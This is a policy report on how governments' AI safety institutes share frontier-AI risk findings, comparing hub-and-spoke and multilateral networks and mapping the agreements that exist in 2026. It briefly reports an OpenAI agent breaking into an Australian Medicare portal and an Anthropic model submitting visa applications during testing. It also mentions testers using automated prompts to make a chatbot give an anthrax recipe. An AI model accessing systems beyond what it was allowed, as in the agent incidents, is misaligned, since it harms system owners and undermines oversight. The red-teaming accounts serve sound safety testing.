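# Hub-and-Spoke and Multilateral Networks for Sharing Frontier AI Risk Information Between Governments

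## Government AI safety bodies and two ways of linking them

Several governments now run offices that test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and study its dangers. This report calls any such office an AI safety body, whatever its official name. These bodies have reason to share their findings with one another, and there are two basic ways to do so. In a hub-and-spoke structure, a term familiar from the study of US alliances, one member (the hub) has a separate link to each of the others (the spokes), which have few or no links among themselves. In a multilateral structure, all members share with all others under common rules. Choosing one structure or a mixture of the two affects who learns of a danger, how soon, and who decides whether to share it.

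### What an AI safety body does

The UK and US governments announced the first two AI safety bodies in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that all three were technical offices inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They did research, worked on standards for testing, and connected governments with industry. Their work centred on safety evaluations, which test a model on a range of tasks to find out, for instance, whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

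The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release and informs policymakers in the UK and allied governments. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes its daily work. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The testers tell the developer about such flaws, and the developer tries to fix them and reports back.

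The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the Commerce Department, which by November 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British body's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Despite its smaller budget, it has good access to developers' models. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers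 can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block.

All of this depends on pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. Testing after release can still find a danger, but by then anyone may be using the model. Most AI safety bodies cannot demand pre-release access. AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and giving it that power would take legislation, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The US testing framework is also voluntary. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, is the exception. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think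 tank CFG, found that it was the only body in the group with regulatory powers.

Developers have reasons to cooperate. Skilled attackers test their products at public expense, and some developers told CFG that they chose Britain's AI Security Institute because it did the best work. But access that depends on goodwill is uneven. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The Star reports that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. Both may be partly right, because developers grant access voluntarily and some may grant more than others.

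### Why a danger in one country matters in another

In June 2026, OpenAI's research team set an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to look into public spending on medicines. The agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the breach only in August. OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September by emailing a general government mailbox, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre heard of the breach on 15 September. Investigators have found no sign that the agent reached personal information. A standing channel with a named recipient would at least have avoided the five-day delay after OpenAI sent the email, though no arrangement between governments could have shortened the weeks before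 OpenAI noticed the breach.

Capabilities also spread without any incident. The AI Security Institute compared closed models, which developers run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On cyber tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If testers find that a closed American model can carry out a serious attack, other governments may therefore have about half a year before people anywhere can run something similar without the developer's safeguards. A government that hears of the finding three months late would lose half of that time to prepare. The half-year figure is an average that may not hold in every case, and it applies only to cyber tasks.

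The risk information these bodies have to share consists of test results, incident reports, warnings, test methods and forecasts about the dangers of frontier AI. OpenAI's email to Canberra was an incident report, though a poor one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, Mythos was the first AI system to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network from start to finish. A skilled human would usually need 20 hours to do this. The same test led AISI to warn about the speed of change, since the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks two years earlier.

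In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which connects AI safety bodies, completed its first guidance document. It covers how to choose benchmarks, how to make two evaluations comparable and how to draw out a model's full ability, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

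Forecasts rely on trends such as the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, which the AI Security Institute tracks. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, or grew about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means growth of nearly 6 times a year. The models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A partner with only the November estimate would have expected these capabilities later than they arrived.

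### Counting the links

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In a hub-and-spoke structure, if one member were the hub, it would need nine links, one to each other member, or n − 1 links for a network of n members. In a multilateral structure, each of the ten members links to the other nine. Multiplying ten by nine counts each link twice, so the total is 45, or n(n − 1)/2. An eleventh member would add one link to the hub-and-spoke structure and ten to the multilateral one.

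The difference, 36, is the number of pairs of spokes. In a pure hub-and-spoke structure, each of these pairs can communicate only through the hub, and only if the hub cooperates.

A link in this count is a channel through which two members can pass information without a third. One common agreement can open all 45 channels at once, whereas a hub may have to negotiate nine separate deals. The count is therefore a better measure of upkeep (secure lines, vetted contacts, staff who answer the telephone) than of diplomatic work. A full member of a multilateral network has to maintain nine relationships, compared with one for a spoke, which is a real burden for a small office.

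Few real networks will match either pure type. A mixed network uses hub links for some information and direct or common links for the rest. In May 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings. If the US is considered the hub, this agreement links two spokes.

### Agreement, possession and the power to forbid

A map of the links between government AI safety bodies is easy to get wrong because formal agreements, possession of information, and the power to forbid its release look alike from outside.

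Membership in the Network does not guarantee access to a model, as Anthropic's Mythos shows. The Network had ten members in April 2026, but AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Mythos for testing, The Star reports. The other eight members could read the findings AISI published six days after Anthropic's announcement, but they did not need the Network for that. AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, so a partner who reads only the published summary does not know what else AISI has found.

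The power to forbid access can also lie with the developers' home government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason "because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, gives a more specific reason, that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. AISI's access depended on the goodwill of the developers, who held the models, so the White House could interrupt it with a request, without a treaty or a law. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, access returned after 17 days, when the administration reversed itself. The Straits Times' *US reverses course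 on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work.

Governments can also write their agreements to let them forbid onward sharing, which is when a recipient passes information to a third partner. They usually do this through originator control, the rule that whoever supplied the information decides whether the recipient may pass it on.

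Suppose the governments of four AI safety bodies, A, B, C and D, sign a common agreement to share risk information. Formally, the network is multilateral, with six links, one between each pair of bodies. But the leading developers all work in A's country and give pre-release access only to A. A tests a new model and finds that it can attack power grids. It gives B the full result, C a one-page summary and D a general assurance, on condition that none of them passes on what it receives. C suspects that its summary leaves something out. It has a direct link to B, which has the full result, but the condition stops B from sharing it. Only A's three links carry information about this result, so in practice the structure is hub-and-spoke.

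B, C and D can still use the other three links to exchange test methods or reports of domestic incidents without anyone's permission. A network can thus be multilateral for one kind of information and hub-and-spoke for another, so a single label for the whole network will usually mislead. One important difference between the actual Network and the example is that AISI gets models from the developers rather than from CAISI, which gives the other members a possible second source. The events of September showed that this source also depends on the US government's tolerance.

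### Four tests of a structure

One can judge any of these arrangements on control, trust, leakage, and resilience when the hub fails. Improving one can worsen another, and the hub and spoke governments want different results on each.

Control is the ability to decide who sees a piece of information, when, and on what terms. A hub-and-spoke network gives the hub most of this control, since it can negotiate nine separate agreements and tell a close ally more than a distant one. A spoke controls the information it has supplied only as long as the hub honours originator control. Common rules move some of the hub's discretion to the spokes. In return, the hub gets a stronger claim to whatever the spokes discover themselves.

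Members of a network need to trust a partner's discretion, meaning that it will protect what they give it, and its candour, meaning that what it tells them is accurate and complete. Hub-and-spoke makes discretion easier for everyone to manage, because a spoke has to vet one partner instead of nine and the hub can deal with each spoke on its merits, but it makes candour harder to check, because no spoke can compare the hub's account with what the others heard. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that someone could alter or mute its findings. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. There is no known case of tampering, but a spoke whose only source was CAISI could not detect it. Direct links would let spokes check what the hub tells them, which would also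 give them better grounds to believe an honest hub.

Leakage means that information reaches people its supplier did not intend to have it, through theft, carelessness or prohibited sharing. Hub-and-spoke reduces this risk because fewer people hold copies. Most of the benefit goes to the member that supplies the most sensitive material, normally the hub. Spokes benefit to the extent that they supply secrets, and everyone benefits when a working method of attack stays out of circulation. In a paper for the Network, summarised by the AI Security Institute, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold items such as data on chemical or biological weapons and techniques for defeating safeguards. However, a hub collects everything in one place, so a single break-in there can expose what all ten members know.

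Resilience matters most to the spokes, since the hub may deliberately withhold information, lose key staff, or lose the technical lead that made it useful. If the hub drops out of a pure hub-and-spoke network of ten, the other nine members have no links at all. If the same member leaves a multilateral network, 36 links remain. The remaining members would still lack what only the departed member knew, so spokes that want resilience need some testing ability and access of their own. This is mostly a disadvantage for the hub, because its partners' dependence gives it influence. But a hub with unstable leadership also benefits from partners who can find a danger without it. In April 2026, for example, CAISI's new director lost the job within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and in November the post still had no permanent holder.

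## Mapping the links that exist in late 2026

If the hub failed, how much the partners lost would depend on their other links. Governments have signed many AI partnerships and declarations since 2024, several of which sound alike, so it helps to map them all together and record the same facts about each.

### How to draw the map

A map should start with offices instead of countries, because each report goes to a particular office. At least four US offices matter. CAISI tests models. The National Security Agency (NSA) does classified cyber work and cooperates with its counterparts in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. The Super Intelligence Force,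 a White House task force, takes incident reports from developers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in Washington, where the offices that know most about testing models have little power. A partner linked only to CAISI may therefore be talking to people who have the information it needs but lack the authority to share it.

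The next step is to list every link between two offices and every forum where several meet. For each one, the map should record what information it carries, its legal basis, who can close it, how firmly the commitment to share is worded and whether anyone has used it. A government that says it "will" share has promised more than one that "recognises the value" of sharing, but either promise is weaker evidence of a working link than a test result that one government has sent to another.

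On 13 October 2026, the UK and Canada renewed a partnership, dating from May 2024, that connects AISI with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Its terms are unusually specific. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will hold regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They will also improve how they share information, using Five Eyes channels where appropriate for sensitive reports. They promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

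The link between Britain and Canada rests on a political commitment, which either government could drop without breaking a treaty. Test methods can go directly from AISI to the Canadian testers, but a sensitive report would probably take a longer and more fragile route. Five Eyes channels run between security agencies under the alliance's own rules, so the report would pass through one agency in Britain and another in Canada, and either could delay it or decide that the testers did not need it.

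### The Network and its three joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science that governments released at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The US was the first chair, and early priorities included testing models and managing the risks of AI-generated content (DataGuidance, *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). Members announced a joint mission statement, a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content (NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*).

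In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran a first joint test, in which each put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B through the same three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, SQuAD2.0 of questions about a given text, and MMMLU of general knowledge questions in fourteen languages. The teams met weekly and recorded the choices they made. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes explained in its report on the pilot that the teams knew the first two benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models, but used them anyway to learn how to test together.

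Small differences in testing method, or in how testers tune a model for a task, can change the result, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. Governments therefore need shared methods to check each other's warnings. If Singapore finds that a model is dangerous and Britain finds that it is safe, the two governments need to know whether they ran the same test.

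The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The joint report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. It covers the strength of the models' safeguards, the quality of their refusals, the reliability of the evaluators and lessons for developers. An institute that works only in English could not easily have produced these findings, which concern models as well as methods.

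The third exercise, published in July 2025, turned to AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. In Singapore's strand, testers ran two models as agents in nine languages and used two other models to judge the agents' behaviour. Human annotators then reviewed the behaviour with access to those judgements. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the participants were more interested in finding problems with the tests themselves than in the results, because agent testing was so new.

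Some members relied on outside help. Australia's contribution came from the national research agency CSIRO, a university institute and two other organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry. This is a sensible way for a small office to participate, but an exercise with so many contributors is poorly suited to sharing secret information.

US participation shrank over these exercises. The US helped run the first, is not listed among the participants in the language tests, and took no part in the third, though its representatives attended the Network's meeting in Vancouver that month. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which records the role of every member institute in all three exercises, found no later ones. If that is right, the Network went at least 15 months without publishing a joint test, while models improved very quickly.

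In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the coordinator as helping to shape the Network's work on measurement. This convening role gives the UK no control over what Japan tells France, so the UK is not a hub in the sense used here. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and remains in the Network, where NIST promises it will continue to advocate for US interests (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026).

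The San Diego discussions led to eight points of agreement, published in February 2026. For example, evaluators should set clear objectives, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain their results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists what the members could not settle, including what information evaluators should share or withhold. They would need to settle that question if the network were one day to carry warnings.

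The first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July 2026 at a meeting in Seoul. It is a guide for independent testers who use existing benchmarks and grade the answers with software. It leaves out attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harmful things, and the interpretation of results. Much of what has alarmed governments in 2026 falls into these categories. For example, the AI Security Institute's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step network attack came from an agent test. According to the institute, NAAIMES members plan to cover agents next.

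### Links between pairs of governments

The US and the UK signed an agreement between their AI safety institutes in April 2024, and two tests later that year show how it worked. The first covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. Before the release, each institute ran its own tests of the model's biological, cyber and software capabilities and its safeguards, and gave its findings to Anthropic. The institutes then published results, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) points out that the only biology results they published were the American ones. Neither the reason nor whether the American testers saw the British biology results is publicly known. Those results may have been sensitive, or there may have been a more ordinary reason.

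The second test was of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. According to NIST, the two institutes again had access for a limited period, ran separate but complementary tests, and told the developer what they found before the public could use the model. In both cases the developer supplied the model, and each government had its own copy to test. This kind of link is more robust than one where a partner sends a summary, because each side can check the other's conclusions. However, it lasts only as long as the developer is willing and able to supply both governments.

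Britain has a third partner, Australia, under an agreement to share research findings. AISI announced the agreement in May 2026. Other pairs of members have surely signed memoranda too, but a signed memorandum is weak evidence that they share information.

There is better evidence of a link between Singapore and South Korea. During the Network's third exercise, their institutes noticed that agents struggled to handle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The two institutes then studied the problem on their own, and *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports the result. They gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started, and looked for five kinds of leak, such as failing to recognise that a password is secret or sending internal material to an outsider. The project also let each institute learn from the other's testing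 experience. Neither the US nor the UK took part, so this is a working link between two likely spokes, and it began with contact in a multilateral forum.

### What developers send to governments

Most of what governments know about unreleased models, and can therefore share, comes from developers. CAISI and AISI get these models only because developers choose to provide them.

A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain powerful models before release, so that security agencies and CAISI can test their cyber capabilities. The benchmark used to decide which models qualify is classified. Officials also reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports while the government put the order into effect, according to the Asia Society. Before the pause, any government could read CAISI's evaluation reports online.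 If the pause lasts and the new results are secret, foreign governments will need a secure channel and American permission to get the same information.

Incident reports have also gone to Washington. In October 2026 Anthropic told the US government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them. The Super Intelligence Force responded by demanding that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Its leaders called this "not optional" but named no penalty (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

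The task force also told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards "the entities involved and the public". On a generous reading, this would cover a foreign ministry whose website an American agent had misused. But the statement contains no procedure for telling other governments and leaves open whether the US would pass on a report about, say, a Canadian hospital. When a developer has to find the right foreign official alone, its message can end up in a general mailbox, as OpenAI's email to Canberra did.

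### Security alliances and summits

The Five Eyes have older and better protected channels than any AI safety body. In June 2026 their cybersecurity agencies issued a joint statement warning that frontier models would transform both cyber attack and defence within "months" instead of years. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency signed for the US, and signals intelligence agencies signed for the other four countries. No AI safety body signed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the statement advised company executives to patch faster, isolate old systems, manage identities better, reduce exposure to attack and rehearse the response to a breach. The five governments can therefore agree on a warning, but the statement contains no test results and no promise to exchange any. The agencies may still exchange them in private.

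In August the five countries' interior and security ministers met in Sydney. The communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), has three paragraphs on AI and national security. The ministers committed to work more closely with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models". They discussed which model characteristics might call for extra government scrutiny, and they shared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. The commitment on access concerns relations with companies, and the sharing the ministers describe had already taken place. They did not promise to tell one another about future dangerous models. Weeks later the White House asked developers to temporarily withhold new models from British testers, which suggests that the five governments did not all understand "timely"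 the same way.

Canada wants a more ambitious body, a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September 2026. Prime Minister Mark Carney had compared such a body to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from many countries, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The board would bring pre-release findings into a common forum, where they are now almost absent. It is still a proposal, and it would need models from American developers and therefore at least the tolerance of the US government. The G7's existing contribution is the Hiroshima AI Process and its reporting framework, which ministers have endorsed as a way to coordinate how countries assess and reduce AI risks, according to CADE's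 *G7 ministers back AI openness*.

The declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026 goes furthest on paper. The first version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), listed six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. The companies listed include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but neither Google nor the US government is listed.

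The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This would help governments that cannot test models themselves. The wording on incidents is softer. The signatories say they are "committed to" information sharing and early warning, but they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government could comply with this passage without ever sending a warning. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

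The most surprising link is between the US and China, which agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which match closely except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

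Neither version defines an incident or names the offices at each end. An earlier attempt shows why this matters. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the US administration changed. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without support from an institution that had both technical knowledge and authority. It also found that China still had no office with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI. If a Chinese official called about an out-of-control AI agent, it is not obvious who in either capital could judge the report and act on it.

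### The map as a table

The table compares these links. The last column is partly inferred from each link's legal basis, because few governments publish the terms on which they could withdraw.

| Link | What it carries | Legal basis | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network, ten members | Test methods, joint exercises, guidance | Statement of intent, mission statement | Each member, for itself |
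| US–UK testing bodies | Parallel tests of unreleased models | Agreement of 2024 | Either government, or a developer that refuses access |
| UK–Canada | Exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods; sensitive reports through Five Eyes | Partnership of 2024, renewed in 2026 | Either government; security agencies for the sensitive part |
| UK–Australia | Research findings | Agreement of 2026 | Either government |
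| Singapore–South Korea | Joint agent tests, testing expertise | Joint project | Either institute |
| Developers to CAISI | Unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | The developer or the US government |
| Developers to AISI | Models before and after release | Voluntary access | The developer; in practice also the White House |
| Developers to the Super Intelligence Force | Incident reports | White House demand, no stated penalty | The White House; a developer could stay silent |
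| Five Eyes cyber agencies | Joint public warnings, classified intelligence | Older intelligence agreements | Each agency, for what it supplies |
| Five Country Ministerial | Lessons from exercises, talks on which models need scrutiny | Communiqué | Any of the five governments, for itself |
| US–China channel | Notice of incidents, once it works | Parallel government statements | Either government |
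| Paris declaration | Published non-sensitive findings; perhaps incident reports later | Political declaration | Each signatory, for itself |
| Technology stability board | Pre-release evaluations, if it comes about | None yet | Does not exist yet |

None of the arrangements in the table rests on a published treaty that obliges one government to warn another about a dangerous model. Almost any government could leave almost any of them within a day. This makes them easy to join, which is probably why there are so many, but it also means that members should not count on still having them in a crisis.

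### Do secrets travel by a different route?

The documents suggest that common forums carry information their members are content to make public, mostly about methods, while sensitive findings move through a few bilateral or Five Eyes links. The first part is well supported. The Network's members wrote that results were secondary in two of their three joint exercises, and their guidance does not extend to interpreting results. The language tests are a partial exception to the focus on methods, since they produced findings about how models behave. The Paris declaration will be a larger exception if its signatories keep their promise to publish. But those findings are public or soon will be, so they give member governments no more information than anyone else gets.

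There is little public evidence that bilateral links carry sensitive information. Only the UK–Canada partnership specifies a route for sensitive reports. American and British testers had good reason to compare findings in 2024, when they worked on the same unreleased models, but no public document records one AI safety body passing a sensitive finding to another. Such sharing may be secret or may not have happened, and outsiders cannot tell which. Bilateral work is also not always secret, since Singapore and South Korea published theirs.

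If Five Eyes channels are the main secure route, most of the Network lacks it. Only four of the ten members belong to the alliance: Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. They form 6 of the Network's 45 pairs, and without the US only 3 would remain. New Zealand has access to the alliance's channels but is not a member of the Network. The six Network members outside the alliance may have other secure lines, for example through military alliances, but none of the AI agreements described here mentions them.

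These links also have more than one centre. The UK is party to three of the four bilateral links between AI safety bodies in the table, and it also coordinates the Network. Judged by signed agreements, the UK looks more like a hub than the US does, but the US has the leading developers and, as September showed, can interrupt the UK's supply. If the American link closed, AISI could still send its own findings to Canada and Australia, but it might have fewer to send. If AISI found something alarming in an unreleased model, it would have a written route for sending a sensitive report to Canada but, under the published agreements described here, none to Japan, South Korea or Kenya.

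## Deciding what each partner may see

Britain and Japan could set up a secure channel for sensitive findings with a short agreement. Deciding which findings to share is harder, because some would help every member prepare, while others would mostly help someone who stole them.

### Two questions about every item

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) contains a detailed proposal for deciding what each partner may see. Thurnherr wrote it for the British and American institutes, which had better access to leading developers than the rest of the Network and so had more to share.

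Thurnherr's procedure applies to items that, if shared, would help members agree about a risk, trust one another or do better work. The institute asks whether the item contains sensitive or proprietary information, such as a developer's trade secrets, and whether a leak could advance capability research or threaten national security, for example by helping someone misuse a model. If both answers are no, the institute shares the item with the whole Network. If either answer is yes, it withholds the item from the Network for now, though it may still give it to a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case, according to its own country's priorities.

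Asking whether information is proprietary protects the institute's supply of information, because developers who give access voluntarily can stop if their secrets spread, while asking about leaks protects everyone else. The two answers can differ. A developer's unpublished product plans are proprietary but would not help anyone build a weapon, and a new method for defeating safeguards may be dangerous even if no company owns it.

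Thurnherr applies the procedure to 14 kinds of information.

| Information | Placing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on building and running an institute | Share with all | Helps other institutes grow |
| Standards for evaluations | Share with all | Helps members design and interpret tests |
| Standards for managing risk | Share with all | Builds agreement on how likely and how serious a risk is |
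| Evaluation software | Share with all | Lets others start testing sooner |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Share with all | Prepares for international incident reporting |
| Early safety and evaluation research | Case by case | Saves duplicate work but may reveal capability research |
| Detailed test methods | Case by case | The same methods can draw out dangerous abilities |
| Risk estimates and capability forecasts | Case by case | May give criminals a reason to seek access to a model |
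| Pre-release test results, shared after release | Case by case | Too much detail may upset the developer |
| Post-release test results | Case by case | Too much detail may upset the developer |
| Reports of cyber incidents at developers | Trusted allies at most | May reveal weaknesses that help someone steal a model |
| Pre-release test results, shared before release | Trusted allies at most | Valuable to commercial and political rivals |
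| Pre-release access to models | Trusted allies at most | Valuable to commercial and political rivals |
| Model weights, private datasets and algorithmic secrets | Trusted allies at most | Valuable to commercial and political rivals |

The main weakness of the procedure is that both questions concern the harm of sharing. An item needs some benefit to enter the procedure, but the size of that benefit does not affect the result. A warning that could prevent a blackout would stay out of the Network if it contained one trade secret, and so would a trivial finding that contained one. Thurnherr discusses the benefits of each category, so a user could weigh them, but the procedure has no step for doing so.

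Even the items in the safest group carry some risk. Thurnherr mentions a research "monoculture", in which institutes stop checking one another because they all work the same way. If every member used the British institute's evaluation software and the software had a fault, they could all make the same mistake and treat their agreement as confirmation.

### What 2026 has overtaken

Thurnherr warned that the framework would need frequent adaptation, and was soon proved right. The paper assumes that Britain and the US both have privileged access to developers. But Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Britain briefly lost access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models in September 2026, and that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Until access returned, Britain, like the other members in Thurnherr's paper, depended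 on what a better-placed government chose to tell it.

Standards for evaluations, such as which models to test and how, looked easy to share in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the US framework of August 2026 covers models' hacking abilities, but the White House did not publish the framework. The advocacy group Protect Democracy then obtained 132 pages of records through a freedom of information request. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Keeping some of it secret is reasonable because a developer that knows the exact test can train a model to do well or badly on it. Governments should still share general standards with everyone, but they should probably decide case by case whether to share exact test questions and thresholds.

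The distinction between results shared before and after release has also become less clear. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still holding the model back from general release. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes the results AISI added in May for a newer version, which completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Thurnherr's categories, read strictly, would have limited these figures to trusted allies, but they were public, and it is hard to see what an attacker gained from them. Success rates show defenders how urgent the problem is without revealing how to carry out the attacks. The amount of detail therefore seems a better guide to who should see a result than the model's release date.

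Results on released models can also be easier to share than Thurnherr expected, at least when testers do not rely on the developer for access. In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives success rates, with margins of error, on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The testers were presumably not very worried about offending the developer. The reported pause in CAISI's evaluation reports must have begun after this publication or allowed exceptions.

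Some forecasts have also become public. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI publishes its estimates of the growth in cyber capabilities. Thurnherr's worry about encouraging criminals applies to a forecast that a particular model will soon help with a particular crime, but hardly to a general trend.

The events of 2026 do not weaken the case for guarding model weights, trade secrets or detailed methods of drawing out dangerous abilities. But Thurnherr's category for cyber incidents covers only attacks on developers, and not cases where a developer's own model breaks into someone else's system, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. The victim's government needs to hear about such a break-in quickly, even if the report contains proprietary information.

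### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) draws a useful distinction for such cases. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in several directions before anything goes wrong. Incident reporting begins when a particular event crosses a threshold. The report normally goes one way, from a company to an authority, and the law often requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering, usually under time pressure and led by the affected developer.

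Thurnherr's questions suit information sharing, such as telling partners that an unreleased model can attack power grids. An incident like the Medicare breach calls for a report and a response, so the sender should first find out who can stop the damage and get them a message they can use. The Forum's scheme covers a company telling an authority. A network of governments would have to add a step in which that authority tells the government of the country where the damage occurred.

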